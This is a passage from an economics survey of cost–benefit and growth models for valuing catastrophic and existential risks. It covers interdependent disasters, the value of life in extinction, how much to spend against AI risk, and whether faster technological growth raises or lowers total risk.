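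In 2013, Pindyck and Neng Wang built a model of production, investment and saving to infer how frequent and severe disasters must be to produce the average returns, growth and investment seen in the United States. They then calculated the largest permanent tax on consumption that people would accept to make disasters rarer or smaller, as a measure of society's willingness to pay.

This method doesn't need a list of past disasters. However, it assumes that disasters explain any part of the return on shares that the rest of the model doesn't, so it overestimates willingness to pay if shares earn more for some other reason. It also treats all disasters as one threat, so it is little help to a government choosing between vaccines and flood defences.

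### Why disasters cannot be judged one at a time

Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that the ordinary cost–benefit rule of approving every project whose benefit exceeds its cost fails when the projects are large enough to change how rich society is.

Suppose two disasters will each certainly halve future consumption, η is 2 and there is no discounting. If only one of them existed, society would pay up to 33 percent of its consumption, now and in the future, to avert it. With both present, averting one is worth 40 percent, because the other makes the future poorer and so makes extra future consumption more valuable. Averting both is worth 60 percent, less than the 80 percent obtained by adding the two separate values. If each costs 35 percent to avert, each passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but society does best by averting only one.

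In the full model, disasters of several types strike at random and each permanently reduces consumption by some proportion. Let wᵢ be willingness to pay to eliminate disaster *i* while the others remain, and let τᵢ be the actual cost, both as permanent shares of consumption. Martin and Pindyck convert these into units of utility:

Bᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)^(1−η) − 1 and Kᵢ = (1 − τᵢ)^(1−η) − 1.

With η above 1, the benefits Bᵢ add up across projects. The costs multiply, because each new tax falls on people whom the earlier taxes have already made poorer. The best set of projects is the one with the highest value of

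(1 + sum of the Bᵢ) / (product of the (1 + Kᵢ)).

If society is already averting disaster 1, it should also avert disaster 2 only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁. This threshold rises with the benefit of averting disaster 1.

Starting with the best project and working down the list can therefore miss the best combination. Suppose one project has *B* = 1 and *K* = 0.5, and two others each have *B* = 0.6 and *K* = 0.25. The first scores 1.33, the highest of any single project. All three together score 1.37, but the two smaller projects without the first score 1.41, the highest of any combination.

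Martin and Pindyck applied the method to seven disasters, setting both growth and pure time preference at 2 percent a year. The table shows the willingness to pay to avert each disaster and whether it belongs in the best set to avert.

| Disaster | Average number per year | Average loss of consumption | Cost of averting it | Willingness to pay, η = 2 | Willingness to pay, η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
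| Major pandemic | 0.02 | 17% | 2% | 15.9% (avert) | 30.9% (avert) |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% (accept) | 18.0% (avert) |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% (avert) | 14.1% (avert) |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% (avert) | 7.9% (accept) |
| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% (avert) | 9.6% (avert) |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% (avert) | 8.2% (accept) |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% (accept) | 2.0% (accept) |

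Averting each disaster on its own is worth more than it costs, but society should not avert all seven, whether η is 2 or 4. When η is 2, the climate project has a benefit–cost ratio of 1.2 in utility terms, below the 1.45 it would need once the five chosen projects are undertaken. A higher η favours the climate project because it gives more weight to rare but severe losses. Averting all seven disasters is worth 34 percent of consumption when η is 2 and 44 percent when η is 4, although the separate values for η = 4 add up to 91 percent.

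Martin and Pindyck call their numbers rough, and the details are not very reliable. Their rate for nuclear terrorism averages one author's estimate of about a 50 percent chance in ten years with others' estimates of about 5 percent. Their cost of preventing pandemics is a guess. Floods rank above bioterrorism because Martin and Pindyck assume that floods cause an average loss of 1 percent, although the underlying study found statistically significant effects after ten years only for the very largest natural disasters. With η at 4, the formula above leaves storms out of the best set by a margin of about a tenth of a percent.

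The problem described by the dismal theorem also arises here. Martin and Pindyck chose a distribution of losses for which expected utility is finite only up to a certain η. For the climate catastrophe, it is no longer finite when η is 5, a value some economists consider reasonable.

The general point about interdependence is sound, but its practical importance depends on scale. Interdependence disappears if η is 1 and hardly matters for a few small projects, though the effects of many small projects can add up. If each project costs 1.5 percent of consumption and is worth 2 percent, society should stop after 17 of them when η is 2 and after 6 when η is 4. A cheap programme that removes a serious danger would easily be worthwhile in any of these cases.

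### Lost lives

A pandemic can kill millions while leaving the survivors about as rich as before. The influenza of 1918–1919 killed roughly 4 to 5 percent of people in Europe and the United States, with little effect on output per survivor. Martin and Pindyck (2020) therefore model two kinds of disaster in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*. One reduces everyone's consumption, and the other kills a random share of the population but leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged.

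The usual utility function gives no sensible value for a death. If η is 2, utility is −1/c, which is minus infinity when consumption is zero. Martin and Pindyck instead use the value of a statistical life, which most studies put at 3 to 10 times lifetime income or consumption. Their earlier paper sets it at six times lifetime consumption, which makes the death of a given share of the population at least as bad as a fall in consumption five times as large. They count the pandemic in the table, which kills 3.5 percent of people, as a 17.5 percent loss of consumption.

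They find that society should be willing to give up more than 10 percent of its consumption every year to eliminate major pandemics. The figure is that high partly because the separate risk of economic collapse lowers expected future consumption, which, as in their earlier paper, raises the benefit of averting another disaster. The value of a statistical life suits this problem because even in a severe pandemic, each person has only a small chance of dying. They count deaths in a catastrophe as a loss but leave open whether a larger population is better in general.

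### Why extinction is different

If consumption falls by 20 percent and then grows at 2 percent a year, it returns to its old level in about 11 years but never catches up with the path it was on before. In these models, the economy always continues from a lower level after a disaster, and further disasters can follow. Extinction instead ends consumption and growth, and rules out any later disasters.

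It also requires adding a constant to the utility function, such as *b* in *b* − 1/c. With utility of −1/c alone, everyone alive has negative utility, so extinction, at a utility of zero, would count as an improvement. The constant has no effect on willingness to pay in Martin and Pindyck's models, but it is crucial for valuing extinction.

If today's consumption is 1 and a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, then *b* equals 7. Extinction then reduces utility by 6 units per person each year, while a permanent halving of consumption reduces it by 1 unit. A permanent 90 percent fall in consumption reduces it by 9 units, which makes the fall worse than extinction. This version of utility implies that life on less than a seventh of today's consumption is not worth living, although most people in history lived on less than a seventh of what people in rich countries consume now.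 Extending a formula for consumption losses therefore cannot give the value of extinction.

When η is above 1, other dangers make it more valuable to avert a consumption disaster, because extra consumption is worth more to poorer people. But they make it less valuable to prevent extinction, because the future that prevention saves will be poorer and perhaps shorter.

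## Cost–benefit estimates of spending against extinction

Economists have mostly estimated how much to spend on preventing extinction by using the value of a statistical life to price the risk, then comparing the result with the cost of prevention.

### Early calculations

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, applied cost–benefit analysis to extinction risks in the 2004 book *Catastrophe*. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, Posner (2006) illustrates the basic rule with tsunamis. If a tsunami kills 250,000 people once a century, the average toll is 2,500 deaths a year. A government should compare the yearly cost of protection with that average, not with the loss from the whole disaster.

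Posner also worked backwards from existing budgets. Dividing yearly spending on a risk by the loss if the disaster happened gives the break-even probability, the annual probability at which spending equals the expected loss. If the real probability is much higher, the government is probably spending too little. *The Big One* (Parson 2007) reviews the results for asteroids, on which the world was spending about $4 million a year. Posner put the loss from extinction at $600 trillion: 6 billion deaths at $50,000 each, doubled to allow for future lives. The break-even probability is then 1 in 150 million a year, not far from the actual frequency of such impacts, once every 50 to 100 million years. For a smaller asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, Posner used $2 million per life. This gave a break-even probability of 1 in 750 million a year, while the estimated probability was 1 in 250,000.

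Posner used a much lower value of life for any risk below one in a million a year. Parson finds none of the reasons for this persuasive. This choice also has the odd result that killing a quarter of humanity counts as five times worse than killing everyone.

The choice also matters for policy. Critics of a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States feared it might start a chain reaction that would destroy the Earth. Posner estimated the collider's net benefits at $400 million and the expected loss from this risk at $500 million, so the collider failed the cost–benefit test. With a lower probability from physicists at the European laboratory CERN, the expected loss falls to $10 million and the collider passes. With both that lower probability and an ordinary value of life, the expected loss is $400 million to $1 billion and the collider fails again.

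Parson's most important objection is that the best budget depends on how the risk responds to spending. Suppose spending *E* reduces the probability *P* of a loss *L*, and each 1 percent increase in *E* lowers *P* by ε percent. The total of spending and expected loss, E + P·L, is smallest when

E = ε · P · L.

Posner's test leaves out ε, which is zero for a risk that nothing can reduce.

In 2007 Jason Matheny estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing extinction-level asteroid impacts. Newberry's *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth Objects* later built on this work. Matheny counted future generations, which makes almost any protection look cheap. If people alive today have 40 years left on average and humanity would otherwise last a million years at its present size, counting everyone multiplies the years of life saved by 25,000. A programme that costs $1 million per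 year of life saved, counting only people alive today, costs $40 per year of life saved when future generations are included.

### The case without future generations

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley object to comparing such figures with the spending limits that governments use for ordinary programmes, because a government that funded every programme within those limits would impose huge costs on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject it. They ask instead how much a government should spend if it cares only about its present citizens and uses its usual methods.

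They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than the usual one of a tenth of humanity. For the next hundred years they use Ord's estimates of 10 percent for an AI catastrophe, 3 percent for an engineered pandemic and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 17 percent. If the risk is the same each decade, that is 1.85 percent per decade. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion, so each American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

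Their programme for the United States includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. The listed items add up to $320 billion over ten years, and the authors allow for $400 billion. They calculate the benefit cautiously:

1. The programme lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points.
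2. Each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 lives on average in a population of 330 million.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the discount rate is 7 percent, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the programme passes a cost–benefit test even if benefits to everyone else are ignored. Under the paper's preferred assumptions (a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

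The reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley find it plausible that, across many imagined versions of the present world, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. On their cautious figures, it would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 points, a thirtieth of the total, which does not seem demanding. But the budget matches the risks poorly. AI accounts for more than half of the risk and gets about 3 percent of the money, while measures against pandemics get over 90 percent. To justify the whole programme on their own, those measures would have to remove about a fifth of the pandemic risk.

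A better argument for the pandemic measures is that they could reduce the risk of another pandemic as bad as Covid-19. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting their annual probability from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. This argument applies to most of the programme and does not depend on forecasting an unprecedented event.

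### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI alone. Jones notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) when faced with a death rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

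The comparison is only suggestive, as Jones acknowledges. The pandemic was short, and there is little reason to think that 4 percent was the right amount. In earlier work, Jones and two co-authors estimated that society would have paid 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid the deaths. The 4 percent was lost output, not a budget anyone chose. The 0.3 percent is roughly the share of people who died despite the precautions, not the risk the precautions removed. People who stayed at home were also mainly protecting themselves, whereas nobody can buy private protection from extinction.

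In the model, a typical person has income *y*, spends *x* on safety and consumes the rest, *c*. At the end of the period everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as *x* rises. (Here δ is the risk for the whole period, not for a year.) The person chooses *x* to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V,

where *V* is the utility of the rest of life for those who survive, and β discounts it to the present. An extra dollar for safety costs u′(c) in lost enjoyment and raises the chance of survival by −δ′(x). The best budget is the one at which the two sides balance:

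u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V.

Let *s* be the share of income spent on safety, and let ε be the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1 percent. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by u′(c)·c gives

s / (1 − s) = ε × δ(x) × [βV / (u′(c)·c)].

So spending depends on its effectiveness, the size of the risk and the value of life measured in years of consumption. This is Parson's formula again, with the value of life as the loss.

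Jones illustrates it with deliberately low numbers. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which is 180 times average yearly consumption of $56,000. If the risk is 1 percent and ε is 0.01, then 0.01 × 1 percent × 180 = 1.8 percent of GDP.

The full model requires more detailed assumptions about how spending reduces risk. In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1 percent and arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it, leaving a risk of 0.75 percent. Relative risk aversion, η, is 2, and future generations are given no weight. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

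| Change from the baseline | Best spending, percent of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 |

The last case adds a future population the size of today's and values each new life twice as much as the remaining life of a typical American adult.

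Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Under the baseline assumptions, for example, optimal spending is zero if the risk is only 0.1 percent, or if spending can remove only a tenth of the risk. When the risk can be as high as 10 percent, the average rises to 20.7 percent of GDP.

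### One year's cost, ten years' benefit

These budgets cost more than they are worth under Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP, or about $134,000 per American, and lowers the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 to each person, a quarter of its cost. A smaller budget would also cost more than it is worth, because at the baseline even the first dollar yields only about 40 cents in benefits.

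The discrepancy seems to arise because the model counts ten years of effect from safety spending but only one year of lost consumption. It therefore compares a yearly cost with a total benefit, which is the mistake that Posner's tsunami rule guards against.

Counting all ten years of lost consumption has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. Jones's 15.8 percent is then the best budget for a 10 percent risk, and 8.3 percent for a 5 percent risk. At the baseline risk of 1 percent, the best budget is zero, and spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. If one future generation counts, the best budget at a 1 percent risk is about 5 percent of GDP. The simple example gives a total of 1.8 percent of one year's GDP, or 0.18 percent a year for a decade, which is still around $55 billion a year for the United States.

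Jones's broad conclusion therefore holds if the risk is 5 percent or more, but not if it is the 1 percent that Jones calls conservative. The higher figure comes from a survey of AI researchers whose median answers were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who discussed the paper at the conference, pointed to framing effects, overconfidence and other possible biases in such surveys. Reasonable people could easily disagree about whether the risk is 1 or 5 percent, and here that difference changes the recommended spending from nothing to a twelfth of GDP.

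### Does spending reduce the risk?

Nobody has measured how much AI risk falls when safety spending rises. Jones chose the effectiveness figures because they seemed plausible, and Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, questions the 0.01 in the simple example. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* very roughly estimates that lowering the probability of human extinction by 0.01 percent would cost between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year. If this means one chance in 10,000, the reduction would be worth about $340 billion to Americans at $10 million per life. The estimated cost therefore ranges from about 0.3 percent of that benefit to about ten times the benefit.

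It is also unclear what the money would buy. The economist Joshua Gans argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI progress dramatically. In *I think we will be ok*, he expects no such slowdown because AI is too valuable. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect AI development itself. The main drawback of safety measures might then be that they delay the benefits of AI. Jones's model leaves out this effect because it takes income as given, though Jones examined the trade-off between growth and risk in a 2024 paper.

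Lashkari suggests two further changes to the model. One is to let society learn about the danger as AI develops and adjust its spending. The other is to assume that people dislike unknown probabilities and choose the policy with the best worst case. This second change can lower the recommended safety spending, because the best budget is zero if the worst case is a high risk that money cannot reduce.

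### The value of a life when everyone dies

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from the choices of workers who accept dangerous jobs for higher wages and drivers who pay for airbags. These people make their choices in a world that will carry on if they die. Adding up the values treats extinction as equivalent to 8 billion separate deaths, which Lashkari questions.

People might pay more to avoid dying in an extinction than to avoid an ordinary death, because extinction would also kill their children and end any project that others might have continued. They might also pay less, because nobody would be left to grieve or to go without their support, and some philosophers doubt that extinction is bad at all. Barrett (2017) suggests that a typical value of a statistical life may be inappropriate at the scale of a global catastrophe, and compares the cost-effectiveness of measures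 instead.

Parson notes that in standard theory, willingness to pay is proportional to risk only up to a risk of about 1 in 1,000. At $10 million per life, removing a 1 percent risk is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's income per person and more than many people could pay. Jones's model partly allows for this, because each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, but checks Jones's value of life against what the United States has spent on asteroid defence. An asteroid impact could also cause extinction, and the public supports defending against one. In a 2023 survey, only 9 percent of Americans thought that NASA should not do this work.

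Chevalier estimates that about $3 billion of spending reduced the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. In a population of 340 million, this saves about 4,000 lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's comparable figure is $7.5 million. UVA Darden's *Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection* finds that the NEO Surveyor, a planned asteroid-hunting space telescope, is worth its cost if a life is worth more than $3 million.

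The low spending does not prove that people put a low value on preventing extinction. Chevalier's inference holds only if further spending would reduce the risk as cheaply as the first $3 billion did, but a society that has already bought the cheapest protection may have good reason to stop. Chevalier also suggests that voters may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. The Australian Treasury lecture adds that politicians get little credit for a disaster that never happens.

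Governments may also be waiting for others to pay. Chevalier notes that governments outside the United States and Europe spend almost nothing on asteroid defence. The problem could be worse with AI, because a country that restrains its own developers may give others a reason to speed up. Shulman and Thornley see some room for cooperation. A $1 trillion measure that reduced catastrophic risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail their cautious test for the United States alone, but could pass if several countries shared the cost.

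The sum of individual values is therefore best understood as a rough estimate of what people alive today would pay for their own safety, and it does not measure how bad extinction would be.

### Actual spending on AI safety

There seems to be no reliable total for what the world spends on AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)*, a post about a related model, describes spending as "close to zero dollars". An online essay claims in its title that *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), or a factor of more than a thousand. If the target is 1 percent of American GDP, that would put spending under about $310 million a year, but this is weak evidence of the total. One reader asked in reply how much risk reduction per dollar the calculation assumed.

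Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and put the minimum at 1 percent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Lashkari estimated that all investment in AI came to about 1 percent of GDP at the time of the conference. Shulman and Thornley's programme includes only about $1 billion a year for AI.

In slides from August 2025, Jones calls spending $100 billion straightforward to justify. This would cost each American about $300, so at $10 million per life it would have to reduce the risk of extinction by 3 in 100,000 to be worthwhile. Under Jones's baseline assumption about effectiveness, it would reduce the risk by only about 1 in 100,000. The first safety projects would therefore have to be nearly three times as effective as the baseline. That is quite possible if current spending is as low as these sources suggest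 and good projects still lack money.

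## Models in which growth and existential risk interact

Jones's model of safety spending takes income as given. But the research that makes people richer can also create new dangers, and richer people may be willing to pay more to avoid them. Economists who model these links disagree about whether faster growth makes extinction more or less likely.

### Why richer people want more safety

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a 2016 paper in which Jones let inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology. The best balance between the two depends on η. In the earlier example, with η at 2 and utility of 7 − 1/c, a year of life is worth six times today's yearly consumption. If consumption doubles, a year of life becomes worth 13 times yearly consumption at the new level, and if consumption quadruples, 27 times. With η at 1, quadrupling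 consumption raises the multiple only from 6 to 7.4.

People who already have most of what they want gain little from consuming more, but an extra year of life lets them enjoy all of it. When η is above 1, a growing economy should therefore move researchers towards safety, even if consumption then grows more slowly. This is because safety is worth more and competes for the same researchers, not because growth is bad.

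### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In the simplest version, summarised in Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance's *Markus Academy Chad Jones 26 May 2023* (2023), a planner chooses how many years to use AI. Each year raises consumption by a proportion *g* and carries a probability δ of extinction. Another year adds g·u′(c)·c to utility and puts u(c) at risk, so the planner should continue as long as

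g/δ > u(c) / (u′(c)·c).

The right-hand side is the value of a year of life, in years of consumption. Suppose AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, and a year of life is initially worth 6 years of consumption. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth 10. If η is 1, that takes 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold over that time, and the cumulative chance of extinction is 33 percent. If η is 2, it takes four and a half years, with a 4 percent cumulative chance of extinction.

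Many people think of superintelligent AI as a single gamble instead. The table gives the largest one-time risk of extinction that a self-interested person should accept to raise growth permanently from 2 to 10 percent. It assumes a pure time preference of 1 percent and a 1 percent yearly chance of dying, which AI halves in the last column. (Whether AI could produce 10 percent growth is a separate question.)

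| η | Faster growth only | Faster growth and longer life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 59% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% |

When η is above 1, utility has a ceiling, and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. If AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight, the acceptable risk would still be only 7.1 percent with η at 2 and 2.6 percent with η at 3. The gains from longer life have no such ceiling. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, Jones likewise concludes that even infinite wealth might not justify the risk, but longer lives could.

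The last column depends heavily on the assumption that people are self-interested. To a person who expects to die anyway, extinction mainly means dying earlier, and better medicine can make up for that risk. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept far less risk. The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner compare a wider range of futures, from a fully automated economy that serves human welfare to several kinds of AI takeover. They conclude that even unlikely catastrophes justify large investments in safety. In some versions of their model, a typical person would prefer that nobody develop transformative AI. But the probability of doom is an assumption in such a model. AI researchers' median answers of 5 and 10 percent both exceed the 4.9 percent in the table.

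### Adopting a technology while learning about it

In Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's 2024 model, a new technology raises productivity in many sectors but may prove dangerous, and after a disaster some sectors that use it cannot switch back. Time without a disaster is evidence of safety, so it is usually best to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a technology is dangerous, and a dangerous one causes a disaster at a rate of 10 percent a year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 8 percent.

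If damage is large and proportional to productivity, it can be better to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster, because there is more to lose by committing to it too early. Firms adopt too quickly when they don't bear all of the damage.

This works best for harms that people can survive and study. Years without a disaster also give little evidence about the risk from AI if each new model differs greatly from the last.

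### Why speed can lower total risk

Economic stagnation is risky if the world is already dangerous. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that earlier work overlooked this risk by assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe. They find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

In a 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a hazard rate that depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Plotting the hazard rate against time gives a hazard curve, and the area under it is cumulative risk, *X*. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−X). Technology passes through each level once, so the same area can be added up by technology level instead of by year:

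X = ∫ δ(A_t) dt = ∫ δ(A) · (1/Ȧ) dA.

Here Ȧ is how much technology advances each year, and 1/Ȧ is the time spent on each unit of progress. Suppose humanity must pass through a range of technology levels at which the hazard rate is 0.2 percent a year, after which it is safe. At today's pace this takes 100 years, and the chance of catastrophe over that time is 18 percent. Doubling the pace cuts the time to 50 years and the chance to 9.5 percent.

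In this model, catastrophe is eventually certain if the hazard rate never falls towards zero, as happens under permanent stagnation. Faster progress cannot raise the probability of catastrophe in that case, so speeding up all technology either lowers the chance that catastrophe ever happens or leaves it unchanged.

The chance of surviving forever is a strange measure of success, though. A world whose hazard rate fell to 0.001 percent a year and stayed there would have zero chance of surviving forever, yet it could expect to last 100,000 years. Delaying a catastrophe is also worth a lot to the people who would otherwise die in it.

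### A planner who buys safety

The argument so far gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce risk. Let *z* be the share of potential consumption that people actually consume, so that C = A·z, and let the hazard rate be

δ = h · A^α · z^β,

where *h* is a constant. With α at 1 and β at 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard, while halving *z* cuts it to a quarter. If technology doubles and the planner spends the whole gain on safety, consumption stays the same and the hazard halves.

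Once the planner starts to give up consumption, the best policy satisfies

C^(1−η) = β · δ · V.

The left-hand side is the utility lost from a small proportional cut in consumption. The right-hand side is the benefit from lower risk, where *V* is the expected value of the future.

1. When people are poor, the cost exceeds the benefit even at z = 1. The planner gives up nothing, and the hazard rises with technology.
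2. As people become richer, *V* rises. If η is above 1, the cost of giving up consumption also falls. Eventually safety becomes worth buying.
3. From then on, *V* approaches a ceiling while C^(1−η) keeps falling, so δ must fall too. With η at 1.5, each doubling of consumption eventually cuts the hazard rate by 29 percent.

Risk therefore rises and then falls, as some kinds of pollution do when countries become richer, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Survival forever is possible only if η is above 1. If η is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, too slowly to keep cumulative risk finite. If η is below 1, the hazard rate levels off above zero.

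This explains the time of perils in economic terms, as a period when people can already destroy themselves but are not yet rich enough to pay for safety. According to a *Summary* on an online forum, Thorstad considered an earlier version of the model the best argument for the hypothesis. He objected that it treated consumption as the source of risk, when new technology is the more plausible source. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model, in which risk rises with technology, avoids this problem.

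In their simulation, η is 1.5, technology grows at 2 percent a year and the rate of pure time preference is 2 percent. They set today's hazard rate at 0.1 percent a year to match Stern's figure. The hazard rate rises for about 25 years and then falls, and the chance of surviving forever is about 65 percent. A sudden jump in technology equal to ten years of progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

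The planner gives up a lot of consumption for this. In the long run, consumption grows at only 0.8 percent a year, because *z* falls by 1.2 percent a year. After a century at that rate, *z* would be 30 percent of its starting value. By contrast, Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly one millionth of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this a great underestimate because it leaves out, for example, the consumption lost to regulation. Even so, the world is sacrificing far less than their planner does to become safe.

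### Speeding up one technology alone

The favourable result without a planner requires everything that affects risk to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which dangerous technology can speed up but protection cannot. Scaled so that the hazard rate starts at 1 percent a year, it is

δ = 0.01 · A · (1 + t)^(−2).

The last factor represents policies and tools that improve over time at a rate that does not depend on how fast *A* grows. If *A* grows slowly, with A = (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard rate is 0.01·(1 + t)^(−1.5) and cumulative risk over all time is 0.02. If *A* grows faster, with A = (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard rate is 0.01·(1 + t)^(−0.5) and cumulative risk after *t* years is 0.02·(√(1 + t) − 1), which grows without limit.

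| Years from now | Chance of survival, slow path | Chance of survival, fast path |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 14% |
| 1 million | 98% | 2 in a billion |

The hazard rate falls every year on both paths, but on the fast one it falls too slowly for humanity to survive. This matters for AI because companies can speed up AI systems without speeding up the laws, institutions and safety research that protect people from them. *AI acceleration* ends by suggesting that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all", but that does not follow from a result about speeding up everything at once.

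### Risk from having a technology and risk from creating it

The hazard in these models is state risk, which lasts as long as a dangerous technology exists. Transition risk, by contrast, comes from introducing something new. Jones's 2016 paper includes a "Russian roulette" model of transition risk. If ten experiments each carry a 1 percent chance of destroying the world, the total risk is 9.6 percent whether they take ten years or a hundred, but stopping after five cuts it to 4.9 percent.

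If experiments are more dangerous when several happen at once, faster technological progress itself adds risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this by letting the yearly hazard rise with Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of technological progress. Without a safety policy, cumulative risk rises with speed if ζ is above 1. If ζ is 2, for example, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard but halves the time needed to reach a given level of technology, so total risk doubles.

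A planner who is already buying safety can reverse this, because a higher hazard makes more protection worthwhile. With the simulation's values of β and η, a brief acceleration lowers total risk if ζ is below 5. This assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments, as testing wastewater for new pathogens does but protective equipment for each laboratory does not.

When both kinds of risk are present, the safest speed can lie between zero and the maximum. According to the December 2025 text, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest speed stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. For example, let *v* be speed relative to today's, and let the risk per unit of progress be a/v + b·v, where *a* measures state risk and *b* transition risk. The safest speed is then √(a/b). If the two risks are equal today, today's speed is the safest. If transition risk is 25 times as large,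 the safest speed is a fifth of today's, and slowing to it cuts the risk per unit of progress by more than 60 percent. Two people could therefore accept the same model and want opposite policies if one worries mainly about nuclear war, a state risk, and the other about new AI systems, a transition risk.

A slowdown may also allow time for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path some months late. Computing power quadruples each year, so a company that starts a year late needs an eighth of its computing power for that path instead of half. The rest can go to more safety research or to customers. In Gan's scenario, a delay of up to a year reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent. These figures are based on judgements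 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than on measurements.

### Who pays for survival?

Real governments and companies differ from the planner in these models because each bears only part of the loss from a catastrophe. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Andrew Leigh calls survival a global public good because its benefits cross borders. Future generations benefit too, but cannot vote, bargain or buy insurance today.

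Suppose ten equal countries share the benefit of safety spending, and each 1 percent rise in total spending lowers the risk by 0.5 percent. If every country counts only its own losses, together they spend 22 percent of the amount that is best for all ten, and the risk is 2.2 times what it would be at that amount. If each country also ignores nine-tenths of its own loss because it falls on later generations, total spending drops to 5 percent of the best amount, and the risk is 4.6 times what it would be at the best amount.

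Leigh writes extinction risk as δ(*A*, *D*), where *A* is dangerous capability and *D* is defensive capacity. A company can sell a more capable model, but much of the benefit of its safety research goes to rivals and to people not yet born. Markets therefore push *A* ahead of *D*, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample.

### A race between two firms

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing firms that each decide when to stop developing a technology. Whichever firm is ahead creates the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm that stops developing still earns profits from what it has already built.

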